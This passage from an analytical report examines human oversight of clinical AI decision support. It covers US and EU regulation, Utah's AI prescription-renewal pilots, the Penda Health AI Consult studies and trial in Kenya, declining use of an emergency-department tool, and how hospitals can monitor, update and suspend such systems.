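Sometimes a doctor who disagrees with the AI has to act before anyone knows which of them is right. In another of their examples, a doctor suspects a stomach problem in a 68-year-old and would send the patient home, while the AI flags a possible heart condition and recommends admission. A few hours of observation and a blood test for heart damage are a small burden compared with the harm of sending home someone who is having a heart attack, so the doctor can agree to the test without accepting that the AI is probably right.

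### The law in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines.
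- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, is more permissive than the 2022 version. In 2022, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still falls outside the exemption, since the professional has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

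These conditions only roughly separate a teammate from a system that just issues verdicts. Mammography software remains a device however well it explains its results, because it analyses images. A program could also meet the last condition by showing its sources to a doctor who never opens them, because the condition requires only that she be able to review the basis for its recommendations.

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organizations that use the AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a clinician to approve every decision, and the amount of oversight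 depends on the risk and on how independently the system works. A program that handles clear cases alone could therefore comply if staff can monitor it and step in.

None of this is binding yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, which should include most medical devices. Until then, EU hospitals have the existing law on medical devices but no specific legal standard for human oversight of AI.

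### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting software decide without a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that a 2024 state law created an office that can temporarily waive particular rules for companies testing AI. The office's first agreement covering prescriptions was with Doctronic, whose software renews them.

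The patient verifies her identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds nothing wrong, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

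The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for three stages of review. Doctors check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. They check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided she doesn't deal with the patient or another provider herself. That protects her licence, but it is less clear how courts would divide the blame if a patient were injured. Injured patients can still sue the company, and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have hardly had to consider such claims.

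Other companies have followed with narrower or slightly different tasks.

| Company | What its software may do | Review by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | A physician checks the first 250 requests |
| August AI | Renew long-term medicines for stable adults | Before the patient gets the medicine at first, afterwards in later stages |
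| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients beforehand, next 400 weekly afterwards, then at least 10% a month |

The details about August AI come from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla's app differs most from the others because it chooses a new treatment, but acne creams are the least dangerous drugs in the table. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

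Published results cover only Doctronic's first months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software referred the other 28% and that the physicians agreed with 69% of those referrals. Out of 100 requests, then, physicians disagreed with six or seven renewal recommendations and about nine referrals.

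Some of the six or seven disputed approvals per 100 are probably matters of opinion. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with one another. After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses put the risk in the disputed cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

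More importantly, a clinician still had to authorize every renewal during this period, even though many headlines described renewals without a doctor. The figures therefore can't show how patients fare once that supervision ends.

Doctors also check few renewals before that point. The program covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If each of the first 250 patients renews one drug, doctors will check an average of 1.3 renewals per drug. The agreement specifies 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a check of 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. If doctors found no serious mistakes among 250 renewals, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among the next 1,000 either, it could still be as high as about 0.24%.

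Another weakness is that a list of permitted drugs cannot show whether a renewal is safe, because that depends on the patient as much as on the drug. The list includes the ACE inhibitor lisinopril, the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide and ibuprofen. Each is a routine renewal for many patients, but these kinds of drug can injure the kidneys when taken together. The software is supposed to review everything the patient takes, so it may catch the combination. The list also includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a wrong approval could cause a bleed and a wrong refusal could cause a stroke.

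That makes the patient's record important. In May, the state considered whether to require access to it (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The state's later slides for the medical board list improved requirements on records and continuity of care.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board had objected that nobody consulted it and that the program put residents at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state kept the program but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Meeting the board first is better, since the people who discipline doctors know a good deal about how prescribing goes wrong.

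A state can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Software that acts without a professional can't use the decision-support exemption, because nobody is there to review the basis for its decisions. The program therefore depends partly on the FDA's restraint, which could end after a change of policy or a serious injury.

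### Sorting the decisions

Whether a decision needs a clinician depends mostly on four things: how badly a mistake could harm the patient, whether anyone could undo it, how easily someone could check the answer before acting on it, and how accurate the system has proved to be on that kind of case. A hospital shouldn't average these, because excellent accuracy on written cases, for example, doesn't make up for being unable to check the answer or undo a mistake.

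An arrangement can also change as evidence comes in. If independent reviewers checked thousands of blood-pressure renewals and found very few serious mistakes, the clinician's approval would add little. For the small clot in the lung, better evidence would improve the advice, but the patient would still have to choose. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Decision | Stakes | Reversibility | Checkability | Measured accuracy | Who should decide |
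|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blood cells | Moderate | Easy to repeat | Good, against a second count | High, with long experience | Machine |
| Renewing an acne cream | Low | Good, the patient can stop | Good, the patient sees the effect | Little published yet | Machine, after a supervised start and with a clinician available |
| Renewing a blood-pressure tablet for a stable patient | Moderate | Usually good | Good, if recent tests are on record | Early agreement figures only | Machine proposes, clinician approves until independent results are in |
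| Renewing an anticoagulant | High | Poor after a bleed or stroke | Partial, depends on kidney tests and other drugs | No separate results | Clinician or pharmacist, with the machine's checks |
| Reading a screening mammogram | High | Poor if the delay lets a cancer spread | Partial, a second reader can also miss it | Large randomized trial, always with a radiologist | One radiologist with AI, two when the AI sees a higher risk |
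| Diagnosing an emergency patient | High | Often poor | Partial, through further tests | Promising, but from few real patients | Clinician, after an independent opinion from the machine |
| Treating a small lung clot in a patient prone to bleeding | High | Poor | Poor, with no single right answer | None | Patient and clinician, with the machine's estimates |

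## Testing the team in real care and watching it afterwards

A hospital that sorts decisions by measured accuracy has to measure that accuracy on its own patients, with its own staff. It can do this in four steps, each of which costs more than the one before and can reveal problems that the earlier steps miss.

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Clinicians and software answer prepared cases, separately and together | Whether the team does better than either alone when all the facts are on the page | How they do when someone has to find the facts |
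| Silent running | The software reads live records and stores its answers without showing them | Accuracy on local patients, number of warnings | What clinicians would do with the answers |
| Limited trial | Some clinicians, chosen at random, get the software | The effect on decisions and, if the trial is large enough, on patients | Rare harms and slow changes, such as lost skill |
| Routine use | Everyone gets the software and the hospital keeps watching | Rare harms, fading use, trouble after updates | Whether the software caused a change, since nobody is left to compare with |

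Software often performs worse when it moves from old records to live patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, describes these drops in performance in studies that followed tools at several sites, although deaths among high-risk patients still fell. Only eight of the review's 20 studies tested software in live or prospective settings.

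Running the software silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, lets the hospital compare clinicians alone with the software alone using a single set of visits. Someone independent still has to judge which was right. The hospital also needs a rule for what happens if the software flags a lethal overdose. One option is for a pharmacist to see the most serious warnings immediately and phone the ward. This spoils the comparison for a few patients, which is a small drawback.

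### A safety check in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025 it gave a randomly chosen half of them an LLM safety check called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't, covering 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits.

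Whenever the clinician finished a field in the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software automatically sent the record so far to the LLM, which answered in under three seconds on average. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant moderate concerns, which she could open or ignore. She had to acknowledge a red pop-up warning before continuing, but she didn't have to change her decision.

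Penda reached this design after problems with earlier versions. One version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and didn't like to take it back. When there was no green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The tool also became too slow to be useful when many clinicians used it at once in live care, a problem that testing before launch hadn't revealed.

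To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
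| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

About five or six fewer visits in every 100 had a diagnostic error, and about seven fewer had a treatment error. The reported figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. Rates that high must include many errors that would never hurt anyone, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between two physicians judging the same visit was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

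The raters also saw only the notes. A tool that warns about missing details will lead clinicians to write fuller notes, which make the same care look better. This problem is worst for history-taking, where the study found the largest effect. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

### What changed when Penda pushed

At first, clinicians who saw the tool's warnings mostly carried on as if they hadn't. Penda ran the tool silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, to count how often each group finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. The share started at 35% to 40% in both groups.

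From March, Penda encouraged clinicians to use the AI. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers showed real cases in which a warning had helped, and each clinician received her rate of unresolved warnings and her rank among her peers. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13%, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%.

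Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that encouragement works. It probably does, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and clinicians had had time to learn it. The fall in unresolved warnings is much clearer than the changes in the error figures. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that both of those changes could be due to chance, and the reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly larger before the encouragement began.

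Making that rate a target is risky, though. When the last warning about a diagnosis was red, raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 21% when it was green. The warnings were informative, but raters found about half of the diagnoses left with a red warning acceptable. A clinician whose manager ranks her on unresolved warnings has a reason to follow the wrong ones too. Penda could have reduced that pressure by ranking clinicians only on warnings that a reviewer had confirmed.

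Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, but it didn't fall in the other group. This looks like learning rather than deskilling, at least over eleven weeks. However, the clinicians still had the tool, and some of what they learned may have been how to write notes that don't set off its warnings.

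Patients in the two groups did about equally well. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had answers from fewer than four in ten patients. Its safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. iAfrica, a news site, reports that two patients died during the study and that reviewers thought both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the tool's warnings.

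### The randomised trial that followed

A stricter trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and research staff phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

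Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial found no significant effect. The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one more).

The adjusted figure favours the tool even though the raw percentages slightly favour the control group, probably because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If patients at some clinics do worse whoever treats them, the raw comparison is misleading and the adjustment helps. But the hint of a benefit then depends on a statistical model.

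Notes were better with the tool, as in the first study. In a review of 2,000 visits, the recorded diagnosis and the treatment plan each had about 1.7 times the odds of being appropriate with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of better care. But the trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or detection of malnourished children, so part of the gain may be in how clinicians wrote their notes rather than in the care they gave. The tool seemed to pay for itself, since the LLM cost about 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

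The trial also shows where much of the potential benefit was lost. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases, which left 716 unjustified responses. At least 484 of these came from clinicians who had fully or partly followed the advice, even if the panel faulted every clinician who ignored a warning. Only partly following a good warning was apparently the most common failure, and a count of overrides would have missed it.

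This trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to Penda's first month than to the weeks of coaching. Some of the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study and may have kept good habits from it, which would make the groups more alike. Penda also audited its clinicians regularly already, so a clinic with weaker routines might gain more from the tool.

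An average can also hide a few large benefits, since helping a handful of children would hardly change a rate of 2%. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect.

### How many visits a trial needs

Suppose a clinic network wants to know whether a tool lowers the share of visits with an error from 10% to 8%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The usual approximation is:

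visits per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 comes from the two levels of risk. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 visits in each arm.

That would be enough if each visit were independent of the others. But a trial usually has to assign the tool to clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician can't forget on Tuesday what the tool taught her on Monday. A careful clinician makes few errors in all her visits, so her fiftieth visit adds less information than the first visit of somebody new. The network has to multiply the number of visits by:

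1 + (visits per clinician − 1) × correlation

With 50 visits per clinician, even a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Each arm therefore needs about 6,350 visits from 127 clinicians, almost twice as many visits as it would need if they were uncorrelated.

Collecting more visits from each clinician helps only up to a point. With 200 visits per clinician, each arm would still need 80 clinicians and about 16,000 visits. However many visits each clinician contributes, the trial would need at least about 64 clinicians per arm, which is more than Penda had in either of its studies.

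Harm to patients is much rarer than error, so a trial needs many more visits to detect a reduction in harm. The table uses the same relative reduction of one fifth throughout and does not adjust for the similarity between visits to the same clinician.

| Event | Rate without and with the tool | Visits per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| Moderate harm | 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Serious harm | 0.1% and 0.08% | 353,000 |

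Even these figures are optimistic, because the illness itself causes some of the harm, so a fifth fewer errors reduces harm by less than a fifth. If errors cause half of the harm, harm falls by a tenth, and a trial needs roughly four times as many visits to detect an effect half as large. This is a large part of why few studies report patient outcomes, and why trials like SENATOR and OPERAM could enroll well over a thousand patients each and still end without a clear answer.

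Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate was a lot to expect of a tool that only comments on notes. In the trial, 31 patients died or were hospitalized, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospitalizations would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial.

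### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Unlike the Penda tool, which ran automatically, SHAKED, a system that combines several LLMs, ran only when emergency doctors opened it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a four-week trial with 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one with the system and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, and nobody found any harm. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

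Use also fell within each shift. The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with every extra hour on duty (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, if a doctor opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, she would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the drop in use to fatigue. That is plausible, but hours on duty also go with other things, such as a fuller department or more patients whose diagnosis is already settled. The cause matters for the remedy, because a tired doctor may need the software to start by itself, while a doctor who already knows the diagnosis doesn't need it. Doctors were also selective about when they used the software, with odds of use three times as high for radiology consultations.

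Whatever the cause, a tool that doctors open least at the end of a shift can't be relied on to catch tired doctors' mistakes. Low use also makes the tool's effect harder to detect in a trial. If the tool helps only when someone opens it, and doctors open it for half their patients, the average effect is half what it would be with full use, and the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

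### What to watch after launch

Many hospitals seem to stop monitoring the software once it is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. The headline overstates the finding, because a hospital may monitor its software without mentioning it in a paper. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that such oversight exists, but that hospitals apply it unevenly and there is little mature evidence from routine care on how to do it.

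Official guidance may be part of the reason. Evans (2026) examined frameworks for developing and evaluating this kind of software and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring it once it was in use. Yet clinicians are the most likely to notice when its advice becomes strange.

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong.

| What to watch | How to measure it | A bad reading |
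|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of eligible patients for whom clinicians open the tool or read its warnings, by hour of shift | A steady fall over weeks, or a steep one within each shift |
| Overrides | Independent review of a monthly sample, including advice that clinicians followed or partly followed | Many wrong overrides, or almost no overrides while planted errors get through |
| Errors by patient group | Reviewed cases split by age, sex, language, site and equipment | One group gets clearly worse while the average holds |
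| Updates | The same old cases run through both versions before the switch | Cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong |
| Unaided performance | Clinicians answer a small share of cases before seeing the advice | A fall from the department's own earlier level |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients a month are over 85, and the system's error rate for them rises from 10% to 20%. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, which is easy to miss.

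Splitting the figures by group creates false alarms, though. With a true error rate of 10%, a group of 50 patients will have ten or more errors by chance in about one month out of 40. A hospital that watches ten such groups should expect a false alarm roughly every four months. After a first bad month, it is sensible to review more cases from that group straight away rather than wait a year for certainty or switch the system off.

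Updates need a case-by-case comparison because totals can hide new errors. Suppose the old version is right on 450 of 500 stored cases and the new one on 455. The new version may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 20 others. If the new errors include missed heart attacks, the hospital should keep the old version. Penda built AI Consult so that it could easily swap one LLM for another, but each swap makes the earlier trial weaker evidence about the current system. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* suggests using monitoring results to decide when the evidence has become weak enough to need a new formal study.

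*Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI that drafts clinical notes, recommends that clinicians write about one note in 20 themselves before looking at the software's version. This is a practical rate for testing unaided performance. A department that applied it to 2,000 diagnoses a month would collect 100 unaided answers. One month's answers would be too few to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, but comparing one quarter with another would usually reveal it.

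### Who can switch it off

During a trial, someone outside the project can usually intervene. In the second Penda trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. An ethics board stopped the Philadelphia trial of a nearly unavoidable drug warning. The boards' oversight ends with the trial, so the hospital then has to set up its own. Otherwise, the decision whether to suspend or stop using the software falls by default to the vendor or to the manager who bought it.

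*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends making a named clinician accountable for each system, with support from a group that includes experts in safety, data and law. The vendor can supply updates, but the hospital keeps its own record of which version is running and decides whether to use each update. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that a plan for rolling back the system should exist before launch, and that patients and frontline staff need an easy way to report problems.

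The named owner may not be reachable at night, so the senior clinician on duty should be able to suspend the system for her ward at once, without asking the vendor or a manager. Any nurse or pharmacist should be able to ask her to do so. Restarting it should require approval from both the named owner and at least one person with no stake in the project's success, after they have found out what went wrong.

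The hospital should also write down in advance which findings will lead it to suspend the system, such as one serious injury that followed the system's advice, or a share of unsafe advice above an agreed limit. Otherwise, it will have to decide whether a rate like the 4% in the Penda trial is acceptable while people are already arguing about it, including those who championed the software.

Suspending the system also carries a risk, because clinicians used to a safety check may take the absence of a warning as approval. The screen should therefore show that the check is off. A smaller step is often enough, such as hiding one faulty kind of warning or returning to the previous version. Before launch, the hospital should test the off switch on a quiet morning to see whether it works and how long staff take to notice.
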